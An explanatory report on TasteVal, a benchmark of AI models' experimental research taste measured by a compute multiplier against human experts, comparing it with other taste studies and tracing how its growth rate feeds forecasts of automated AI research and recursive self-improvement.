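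Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run, because the size of an error means little without knowing how much scores usually move. If a run's losses so far were 4.6, 4.4 and 4.3, the average change is 0.15. A model that predicts 4.25 when the result is 4.16 is off by 0.09, so its scaled error is 0.6. They capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few very bad predictions wouldn't dominate, then averaged the errors within each task and then across tasks.

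For comparison, predicting that the new score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting that it will equal the best so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors because of chance. To estimate their size, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds, which gave a noise floor of 0.211. The true floor is probably higher, since this figure leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description.

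Models have closed about half of the gap between the last-score rule and the noise floor, which implies an error of about 0.41. At that error, they have closed about 43% of the gap if it is measured from the better of the two simple rules. Progress has been gradual, at about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

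The noise floor may also explain why Fable 5.1 did well with so few repeats. Chance moved a score by only about a fifth of the typical change between experiments, so doing an experiment once was usually enough to detect a change of that size. Repeats would matter more late in a run, when gains are small.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out changes to solutions for eight MLE-bench tasks, then asked five models, including Opus 5.5, to predict the effect of each change. Opus 5.5 was the best forecaster and got the direction of the effect right for 82% of the 269 changes that remained after exclusions. These effects may be easier to predict than the results of real research, because the proposing models were told to make the score worse in half of the cases.

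Opus 5.5's predictions had an *R*² of 0.49, so they accounted for about half of the variation in the results. Bansal and colleagues estimate, assuming bell-shaped distributions, that picking the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea available. Accuracy ranged across tasks from an *R*² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

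Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. Opus 5.5 predicted about 0.61 units of change for each unit that actually occurred. Some underestimation is expected, because a sensible forecaster who is unsure makes predictions that vary less than the results do. In the other direction, each unit of change that Opus 5.5 predicted corresponded to about 0.80 units of actual change (0.49 divided by 0.61). Someone who used it to choose experiments would therefore see slightly smaller changes than it predicted.

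A system can also use forecasts like these to decide which experiments to run. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a language model that predicts what a machine-learning program will output, including whether it will crash. The system uses the model's confidence in its prediction to decide whether to run the program.

### More thinking between experiments

Thinking uses no GPU hours in TasteVal, so a model that thinks longer might get more out of the same experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with Opus 5.0, whose compute multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum.

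When it also had to keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier was 2.11 (interval 1.47 to 2.96). Directly comparing the two versions on six tasks gave the uncertain gain of 1.38. Comparing 2.11 with 1.29 instead would exaggerate the benefit.

The model's behavior changed more clearly than its efficiency. It searched the literature much more widely. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result and listed the conditions for stopping an experiment early. It cancelled 15% of its experiments, up from 6% and slightly above the experts' rate.

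One way thinking could save GPU hours is by improving the models' predictions. In Bansal and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5's *R*² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra improved by similar amounts, but the two weaker models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, hardly improved.

Opus 5.0 with extra thinking cost 42% more per run than Opus 5.5, and their TasteVal scores were statistically indistinguishable.

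## Whether the tasks measure research taste or the optimisation of a score

Researchers disagreed in October 2026 about what Opus 5.5's win on TasteVal showed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, said TasteVal measures metric optimisation. David Pfau, a machine-learning researcher, objected to its definition of taste. Neil Chowdhury was far more impressed, and called the chart of the models' growing compute multipliers the most important since METR's time-horizon chart. He isn't a neutral observer, because he had built MLE-bench with Jaffe and Sherburn.

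All three could be right, because Chowdhury's claim is about how fast an ability is growing, while the other two are about what to call that ability and how much of research it covers.

### Two parts of a three-part definition

Jaffe and Sherburn test two of the three parts of research taste, experiment design and interpretation, but leave out the choice of problem, which other definitions also include. *TastyBench* counts the ability to choose good projects as part of taste. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark include knowing which problems are important, which results to believe and when to abandon an approach.

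By any of these definitions, a model could do very well on TasteVal and still have poor taste, because it might have used the 40 GPU hours on a pointless problem if it had chosen the problem itself. Jaffe and Sherburn list this among their limitations and call what they measure "experimental" taste, so an objection to the definition only slightly weakens their result. The objection matters more when someone applies the 2.3 to research as a whole, or assumes in a forecast that problem choice improves equally fast.

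Hadfield-Menell's claim is harder to answer because it concerns the two parts that TasteVal does cover. TasteVal never grades what a Researcher concludes. Suppose a Researcher in the nine-language task removes the cookie notices and lowers the learning rate in the same experiment, and the loss falls. The Researcher may credit the wrong change and still get full marks for the lower loss.

Several of the models scored above the expert baseline despite their weaker statistical habits, so the multiplier can't be a good measure of interpretation.

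Optimising a metric on a tight compute budget still takes good experimental design. The crudest approach is to try one setting after another, as o1 often did, and o1 ended with a multiplier of 0.07. To do better, a Researcher has to work out which of many possible changes is worth 1.7 GPU hours. TasteVal seems to measure that skill fairly well when the metric is supplied.

Favaro and Clark argue that most AI research resembles optimising a score. Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and in between, people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If they're right, a fast-growing ability to improve a given score would matter whether or not it counts as taste. But researchers often have to decide what to measure before they can improve it.

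### Hiding the score

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the models depend on a ready-made score. They rewrote the descriptions of four tasks to mention a held-out score without explaining how to calculate it, and removed the validation data and validation scores. They tried to keep the descriptions specific enough that success wouldn't depend on luck. Opus 5.0 and the older Opus 4.5 made six attempts at each task.

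| Researcher | Multiplier with score visible (95% interval) | Multiplier with score withheld (95% interval) | Share kept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% (13–110%) |

Both models lost about half of their efficiency or a little more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but it would be surprising if losing the score did no harm.

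In the nine-language task, which wasn't one of the four, a Researcher who didn't know that every language counts equally might divide the training data in proportion to the pool. Zulu would then get about 1.2 million of the 500 million tokens, instead of the 55.5 million it would get from an equal split. The loss on Zulu would probably be very high, and the Researcher would have no validation score in which to see the problem.

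In almost every run, both models responded by building their own evaluation set. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the test score poorly. In the nine-language task, a set taken from the raw pool would be full of menus and cookie notices, while the test text is clean. A model trained on cleaned text could score worse on that set than one trained on raw text, so the Researcher might drop a good idea.

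Choosing a good stand-in for an unknown target is closer to what Hadfield-Menell found missing. Opus 5.0 chose sensibly and kept about half of its efficiency, which suggests that its ability doesn't depend entirely on having a visible score to follow. But the variant still had a hidden score, and somebody else had chosen the problem.

The 0.54 compares Opus 5.0, which couldn't see its scores, with experts who could see theirs. The experts never attempted the version with hidden scores, so the figure doesn't show that they beat the model when the goal is unclear. If hiding the score had left the experts with 80% of their usual efficiency, a like-for-like multiplier would be about 0.54/0.8, or 0.68. If it had left them with 40%, the multiplier would be 1.35 and the model would be ahead. People who build their own measures for a living may cope better than the models did, but nobody has tested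 this. Jaffe and Sherburn treat the 0.54 as a lower bound for the models.

Opus 5.5 didn't attempt these versions either. If it also kept 49%, its multiplier of 2.30 would fall to about 1.1, again measured against experts who could see their scores.

Comparing the two models helps to test Chowdhury's claim. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score visible and about 9.5 times as efficient without it. If newer models were improving only at following a visible score, Opus 5.0's lead should have been smaller without the score. Two models on four tasks can't establish a trend, but these results show no sign that progress is slower when the goal is less clear.

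### Small experiments and quick answers

TasteVal's experiments have a clearer goal than those at leading AI companies, and they are scored quickly and run on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn think the quick scoring and the single chip may also make the models look better than they would in real research.

The TasteVal paper also rates its tasks on METR's messiness rubric, a list of 16 features that make real work harder than a tidy test. Its tasks have 7.5 of these features on average, about twice as many as the tasks in METR's original time-horizon study, which average about 3.7. The average TasteVal task still lacks more than half of the features.

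The 7.5 deserves little weight, because Jaffe and Sherburn assigned it themselves and a simple count treats every feature as equally important. They acknowledge that the features their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research. For instance, no task requires a Researcher to coordinate with other agents in real time, and every task in the main test comes with a clean measure of progress. They also give no rating for actual work at an AI company, so it's unclear how far 7.5 is from the score that work would get.

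One Anthropic project shows what can go wrong in moving from a small test to a large system. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and published the results in April 2026. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, with computing that cost about $18,000.

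The agents designed every experiment themselves, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. As in TasteVal, people had chosen the problem and the scoring. A Researcher in TasteVal would get full credit for a method like this, because only the small-scale score counts. A company would want to know whether the method still worked on its largest models. This is only one case, and human researchers' methods often fail at larger scale too.

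### Judging research proposals

The models look much weaker in studies that test choosing what to work on, which TasteVal leaves out. On the 92 pairs of safety proposals in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model, Fable 5.0, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Opus 5.0 was near chance, although its central estimate on TasteVal is above the best human experts.

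Baig and colleagues obtained the human figure by having ten researchers, each with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, score proposals written by Opus 4.6. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After it, agreement reached 68% on judgments in which a researcher had strong confidence. It rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that the confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

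The benchmark therefore consists of pairs that people found easy to separate, which probably favours people in the comparison. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader also objected that the researchers had talked their judgments over and the models hadn't. A co-author agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had conferred. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while the median expert in TasteVal worked for 67 hours.

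Some of the models' errors had little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5.0 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, much closer to the human figure than its overall score was. These scores imply that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right.

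### Comparing models' ideas with published papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers published in 2026, rather than asking anyone which ideas were better. A proposal could match a paper on its problem, motivation, approach or research plan, and rarer kinds of match counted for more.

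Even the human papers matched one another on only 11% to 14% of this weighted scale. The agents reached about 18% of that human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding the directions a field is working on than at turning them into concrete approaches.

If that were true of Opus 5.5, it would be a problem for TasteVal, which tests the concrete part. But the study's six models were mostly small or cheap, and Opus 5.5 wasn't among them. The choice of problem was weak too. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash could pick any topic in automated research, its proposals matched the problems of only 2% of the human papers, while other human papers matched 19%.

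Resemblance to published work is also a doubtful measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, yet reviewers who didn't know where the documents came from gave its proposals the lowest average rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, but its proposals averaged 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Each model's average is based on only 16 proposals.

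Across all six models, the reviewers rated the proposals' chance of success at 50 on the same scale, compared with 71 for the human papers. Presentation scores differed by only about four points. This contrast is better evidence of weak judgment than the matching scores, but the reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, and that suspicion may have lowered their ratings.

*TastyBench* used another standard, how quickly a paper collects citations. The models predicted this badly, but *TastyBench* says citations are probably a flawed measure of taste. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses no standard. It has models choose between two plausible directions and describes their preferences without marking them right or wrong.

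### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's comparison in *When AI builds itself* comes closer to daily research. The company looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better.

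Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, won 64%. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the 51% doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 was as good as they were. A second researcher would probably have beaten the first at many of these moments too. Anthropic says the comparison isn't like-for-like and uses it mainly to track progress between models.

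The company also tested 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of those comparisons. If Mythos Preview won 64% of comparisons where the researcher went astray and 20% of the rest, researchers would have to go astray about 68% of the time for it to win half of all comparisons. That seems far too often for experienced people, so the researchers were probably still better overall. The low win rate is also some evidence that the judge wasn't simply favouring Claude's answers.

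### Why the results differ

The tests disagree partly because they ask for different decisions and use different standards.

| Test | What the model decides | What counts as right | What it learns from experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | The next experiment on a given problem | A hidden test score | Results of every experiment in the run |
| TASTE | Which of two proposals is better | A confident researcher's scores | Nothing |
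| IdeaTaste | What to study and how | Overlap with later papers | Nothing |
| Anthropic's comparison | The next step in an investigation | A Claude judge that knows how the session ended | Results from the session so far |

The right-hand column probably explains a good deal. A Researcher in TasteVal who can't tell which of two ideas is better can test both and keep the winner. This uses extra GPU hours, but at around 24 experiments per run, Opus 5.5 had room for quite a few bad guesses. In TASTE, a model that can't tell which idea is better will answer wrongly half of the time. Opus 5.0 could therefore be near chance on TASTE and level with the experts on TasteVal without contradiction.

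In the discussion of *TASTE*, one author distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify. The author expects developers to train models on the first kind, because clear scores are easy to collect, but is unsure how much of the improvement will carry over to the second. Choosing a research problem mostly involves the second kind, because a researcher who spends a year on one problem seldom finds out what the alternatives would have yielded.

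In a more direct test, the organisers could give models and experts the same list of problems, let each choose one, and then fund work on all of them. The organisers would still have to decide whether a 5% improvement on one problem was worth more than a 20% improvement on another, and they couldn't determine that from a validation score.

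## The growth rate since December 2025 and its effect on forecasts

GPT-4, released in 2023, has a compute multiplier of 0.03, and Opus 5.5's is 2.30, about 85 times as high before rounding. Most of that rise is recent. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months).

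A doubling every 14 months is about 1.8-fold growth a year, and a doubling every three months is 16-fold. The ends of the interval are about 5-fold and 130-fold a year.

The raw scores are consistent with the estimate. GPT-5.2 scored 0.28, and Opus 5.5, released a little over nine months later, scored 2.30, an increase of about three doublings. Any forecast based on the recent rate extrapolates from those three doublings.

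### How the test finds a break

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted the trend to 17 models that were at the frontier when they were released, and left out three Chinese models that weren't. A single straight line through the logarithms of the multipliers explains 82% of the variation. The models at both ends of the period lie above the line and those in the middle lie below it, as expected if growth was slow at first and then fast. Two lines, one up to the break and one after it, explain 96% of the variation.

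Two lines always fit better than one, because they have twice as many parameters to adjust. The *Chow test* measures whether the improvement is bigger than that alone would produce:

*F* = [(*U*<sub>1</sub> − *U*<sub>2</sub>) / 2] / [*U*<sub>2</sub> / (*n* − 4)]

Here *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of variation that one line and two lines leave unexplained, and *n* is the number of models. With the rounded figures, *F* is (0.14/2) / (0.04/13), or about 23. The published value is 26.5, and rounding can explain the difference.

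Nobody knew the date of the break in advance, so Jaffe and Sherburn tried every release date with at least three models on each side and kept the one with the largest *F*. Picking the best of many dates makes a large *F* more likely even when there is no break. To allow for this, they generated 3,000 artificial series without a break and searched each one in the same way. Fewer than one in a thousand gave an *F* as large as the one from the real data.

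The date of the break is less certain than its existence. In random redraws of the tasks and runs, the break fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of draws and on that of GPT-5.4 in 20%. In most of the rest, it fell on the release of Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.7. The interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months includes this uncertainty about the date, and fixing the date at GPT-5.2 narrows it to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also repeated the analysis with one choice changed at a time, such as comparing every model directly with the experts or replacing the two separate lines with one continuous line that bends. The median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. At least 91% of draws still showed a break in every variant except the one that left out the two newest models, where 82% did. Cutting the runs short made the recent doubling time longer, but it stayed within the original interval for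 budgets of 10 GPU hours or more.

These checks all use the same eight tasks, so they can't show whether other tasks would give the same rate. The test also compares two straight lines only with a single one, and a curve that steepens gradually would fit the data better than a single line too. The scatter of break dates is about as consistent with a gradual bend as with a sudden one.

### Final scores grew steadily

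The performance multiplier, which compares final scores and ignores GPU hours, suggests there was no sudden change. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with an interval from 8.4 to 29.8 months. The search for a break again picked GPT-5.2, but the *F* statistic was only 7.2, and a value that large would occur about 12% of the time if there were no break.

One possible explanation is how scores convert into hours. Across the same 17 models, the logarithm of the compute multiplier rises almost linearly with the performance multiplier. Each doubling of the compute multiplier goes with a gain of about 0.176 in normalised score. This single line explains about 96% of the variation, as much as the two lines with a break in December 2025.

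Now suppose that scores grow at a constant percentage rate, doubling every 14.6 months. A model at 0.25 gains about 0.012 a month, and a model at 1 gains about 0.047. At 0.176 per doubling, the compute multiplier then speeds up without any break in the scores:

| Performance multiplier | Implied doubling time of the compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (about the level of GPT-4) | 14.8 months |
| 0.5 | 7.4 months |
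| 1 (expert baseline) | 3.7 months |
| 1.14 (Opus 5.5) | 3.3 months |

The top and bottom rows are close to the two published rates, so those rates could have arisen without anything special happening in December 2025. This doesn't prove that nothing special happened, because both multipliers come from the same runs and should be closely related anyway.

The compute multiplier is still the better measure for forecasting how fast research will go, because it is in units of chip time. The final scores are a safer guide to whether models suddenly became better at research, since they don't magnify small differences. It would be misleading to say that the models' taste became sixteen times better in a year.

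The two measures also lead to different extrapolations. If scores kept doubling every 14.6 months, growth in the compute multiplier would keep accelerating, and its doubling time would fall below two months once a model's performance multiplier reached 2. But scores may hit a limit first. With the invented losses used earlier for the nine-language task (6.0 for the naive solution and 4.0 for the best expert), a performance multiplier of 2 would need a loss of 2.0, which such a small model may not be able to reach on any selection of the data. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to choose tasks whose best achievable score is far above the experts', so the limit may not be close.

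### The newest models

P-Zero doesn't appear to have published scores for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the successors of two of the strongest models it tested. Their scores would be the first check of the trend against models that weren't used to estimate it.

If Opus 5.5 is typical of the trend, a leading model released two months later should have a multiplier of about 3.7 at the growth rate since December 2025, or about 2.5 at the old rate. The ratio between two models' multipliers is probably uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 either way, so it would be hard to tell from a single new model which rate is right. By September 2027 the difference would be obvious, with a multiplier of about 37 at the newer rate and about 4.2 at the old one.

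### Taste per point of general capability

Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into two existing forecasting models. Both models relate taste to general capability rather than to time, so they first plotted the multipliers against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Here too the trend breaks at GPT-5.2. The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and has doubled every 4.6 since, with an interval from 3.1 to 8.8.

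Together with the monthly rates, these figures imply that general progress sped up from about 13.5 ECI points a year before the break to 18.4 after it, an increase of roughly a third. The growth rate of the compute multiplier rose almost fivefold, so faster general progress explains only a small part of the acceleration. Most of it comes from each ECI point being worth more GPU hours than before.

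Both exercises assume that taste improves as much per ECI point in real research at the leading companies as it does on TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

### The effect on the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model simulates how AI progress might speed itself up. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Research taste strongly affects the model's forecasts because it largely determines how fast AI progresses after coding is fully automated.

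Better taste makes each experiment more useful. The experiments then lead to better algorithms, which produce a more capable model with better taste. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh that, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. The forecasters call this a *taste-only singularity* when gains in taste are enough to cause it without any other source of acceleration.

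Under Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters of 16 August 2026, taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Jaffe and Sherburn substituted 4.6 and ran 10,000 simulations:

| | Doubling about every 8 ECI points | Doubling every 4.6 ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

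The difference between the two growth rates compounds. Over 20 ECI points, taste grows about 6-fold at the slower rate and 20-fold at the faster one.

However, the interval around 4.6 extends to 8.8, so TasteVal's data don't rule out the rate that Kokotajlo was already using. The rise from 51% to 88% comes from using the central estimate, and a value near the top of the interval would have lowered the forecast slightly.

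The exercise also assumes that the recent rate continues throughout the forecast. Late 2028 is about 26 months after the release of Opus 5.5, enough time for nearly nine more doublings at the current rate. Opus 5.5 needs 17 GPU hours to match an expert. Nine doublings would cut that to about two minutes, which can be less than the time it takes to score a single submission.

### The November forecast

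The AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts by more than this exercise would suggest. Its timelines had shortened only slightly by August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

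Lifland and colleagues name a METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, rather than TasteVal, as the biggest single reason their forecasts changed. They read the report as implying that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then kept only the simulated futures that matched this pace, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. They didn't change the model's parameter distributions, so this calculation didn't replace Kokotajlo's rate with TasteVal's 4.6. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how it treated uncertainty about the parameters. It is unclear whether TasteVal influenced that extrapolation.

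The simulations allow a rough comparison with TasteVal. In the median simulated future that matched METR's estimate, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Opus 5.5, released that month, scored higher than the best of a few experts, but only on the experimental part of taste.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the update as one of two prominent reactions to METR's report and notes that there are also many sceptics.

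### A condition for self-sustaining progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which AI progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing didn't grow. Automating all of the research wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might increase faster than the AI systems improved.

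In simplified notation, their condition is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

where *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, and *c* converts efficiency into capability. *Algorithmic efficiency* rises when developers need less training computing to reach the same ability. If one extra ECI point leads to enough new research to gain more than one further point, progress sustains itself.

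Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set *c* at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The condition then becomes *e* > 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means that one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4/16, or 0.087 per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect each ECI point to become more valuable to research over time.

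Jaffe and Sherburn added research taste, which had been left for future work in the original model. In that model, a more capable AI helps because it gets more research work out of the computing that runs AI researchers. Better taste would also make experiments more productive. Since the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 ECI points, each point raises the natural log of effective experimental computing by ln 2/4.6, or 0.151.

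That isn't yet a 15% gain in research effort, because experiments are only one of the inputs. For a company that spends its money efficiently, a small percentage increase in one input raises total effort in proportion to that input's share of spending. So

*e* = *γK* + 0.151*E*

where *K* is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, *E* is the share that goes on experiments, and *γ* is the return to better AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put *γ* at 0.15 to 0.3.

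In a fully automated lab, no spending goes to human researchers and *K* + *E* = 1, so *e* is a weighted average of *γ* and 0.151. The value for experiments, 0.151, is just below the threshold of 0.154, so *γ* must be somewhat above the threshold for the average to exceed it. With *γ* at 0.21, progress is self-sustaining as long as experiments take less than about 95% of spending.

Human salaries change the result. In this model, more capable AI doesn't make the share of spending that goes to salaries more productive, so that share adds nothing to *e*.

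| Human researchers | AI researchers | Experiments | *e* if *γ* = 0.15 | *e* if *γ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.151 | 0.166 |
| 33% | 47% | 20% | 0.100 | 0.170 |
| 33% | 37% | 30% | 0.100 | 0.155 |
| 33% | 7% | 60% | 0.100 | 0.110 |

These divisions of spending are illustrative. If a third of spending still goes to people, the lab needs a *γ* of at least 0.23 even if it spends nothing on experiments. With the most favourable *γ*, 0.3, every dollar moved from AI researchers to experiments lowers *e*, and *e* drops below 0.154 when experiments make up just over 30% of spending.

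Real companies probably look most like the bottom row. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Another estimate is that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The share spent on running AI researchers is unknown, though OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

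The other inputs are also uncertain enough to change the answer. Within TasteVal's interval of 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points per doubling, the 0.151 could be anything from 0.22 to 0.08. Cunningham and colleagues also cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 0.07, below even their current figure of 0.09. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again.

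There is also a risk of counting taste twice. A better AI researcher presumably does more research work partly because it chooses better experiments, so *γ* may already include some of the effect of taste, though Jaffe and Sherburn assume that it doesn't.

### If the other parts of taste improve more slowly

For the AI Futures Model, Jaffe and Sherburn assume that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast per ECI point as the parts they did. They acknowledge that their results are upper bounds if this assumption is wrong.

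Suppose that overall taste is the square root of the product of experimental taste and everything else. If everything else stayed constant, overall taste would double every 9.2 ECI points rather than every 4.6. That is slower than the 8 points Kokotajlo assumed, so TasteVal's result would be a reason to lower the chance of a taste-only singularity. If everything else doubled every 8 points, overall taste would double every 5.8 points, and the forecast would still speed up, but by less.

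Little evidence bears on these rates. Baig and colleagues found that models are worse than people at judging proposals, and Zhong and colleagues found that models' own proposals fall short of published research. But both studies measured ability at one time, and a model that is far behind can still be catching up quickly. In the test with hidden scores, the newer Claude model kept its whole lead over the older one, which mildly supports the assumption, but that test also left out problem choice.

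Growth in experimental taste could also speed up once AI companies train models for it directly, which Jaffe and Sherburn suspect they aren't doing yet. The measured part of taste could then pull further ahead of other parts, such as problem choice, which has few clear scores to train on.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a gap can limit progress. Suppose AI improves only one of two necessary processes, and the total compute needed is the sum of what each uses. If both use the same amount at first, cutting one to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until AI or people improved the other process too.

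## Jack Clark's prediction and the pace of research inside AI companies

In *Import AI 455*, published in May 2026, five months before he cited TasteVal, Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026). He meant an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he also gave a 30% chance by 2027. The two figures imply that he thought such a system about as likely to arrive by the end of 2027 as during 2028.

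Clark argued mainly from benchmark trends, and Anthropic made the same kind of argument in the June essay he co-wrote. One of the essay's examples is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models' success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. But a model can reproduce a paper without any original ideas. Clark considered creativity a key variable for how soon AI could improve itself, and he thought AI systems hadn't yet shown it in a major way.

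By 12 October, when Clark published *Import AI 476*, AI systems had made mathematical breakthroughs that looked creative to him, and he saw signs in TasteVal that they were getting good at AI research too. He now thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, the year he had previously thought more likely.

He gave no new percentage, and the sentence has two possible meanings. If he meant only that 2027 had overtaken 2028 as the most likely year, a shift of a few percentage points from his May estimate would be enough. If he meant that self-improving AI will probably arrive by the end of 2027, his probability rose from 30% to more than 50%, which more than doubled the odds. To justify that rise, evidence has to be more than twice as likely if self-improving AI is coming by then as if it isn't. TasteVal alone seems too weak for that, because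 models could easily become excellent at small, clearly scored experiments even if the harder parts of research took until 2030.

Clark has a stake in the subject because he co-founded Anthropic, which makes Opus 5.5. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in the week of his May forecast, Anthropic announced that it was seeing signs of AI speeding up AI development. Investors may well pay more for a company whose products seem close to improving themselves. But P-Zero ran TasteVal, and Clark's newsletter also covers tests on which Opus 5.5 loses to people. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting, published as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he said he both describes what is happening in AI and helps bring it about. He also asked for restraint and new rules, so it isn't obvious which way his interests would push his forecast.

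### From efficient experiments to creativity

TasteVal is weak evidence of the creativity Clark was waiting for. Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented methods among the models' submissions, and the strongest models did well by combining and adapting published methods.

The human experts didn't invent anything either, which supports Clark's prediction in a different way. If ordinary progress in AI comes mostly from using known methods well, an AI system might build a better successor without being very creative. That would make creativity less important to the forecast than Clark had thought, but it wouldn't show that models are creative.

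His mathematical examples are better evidence of creativity. In the lecture he mentions the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He says that AI systems were responsible for core insights in many such cases. Mathematics is an unusually good field for this because a model can often check an idea with little computing. Testing an idea for training a large model may take weeks of computing, so a model can't test nearly as many.

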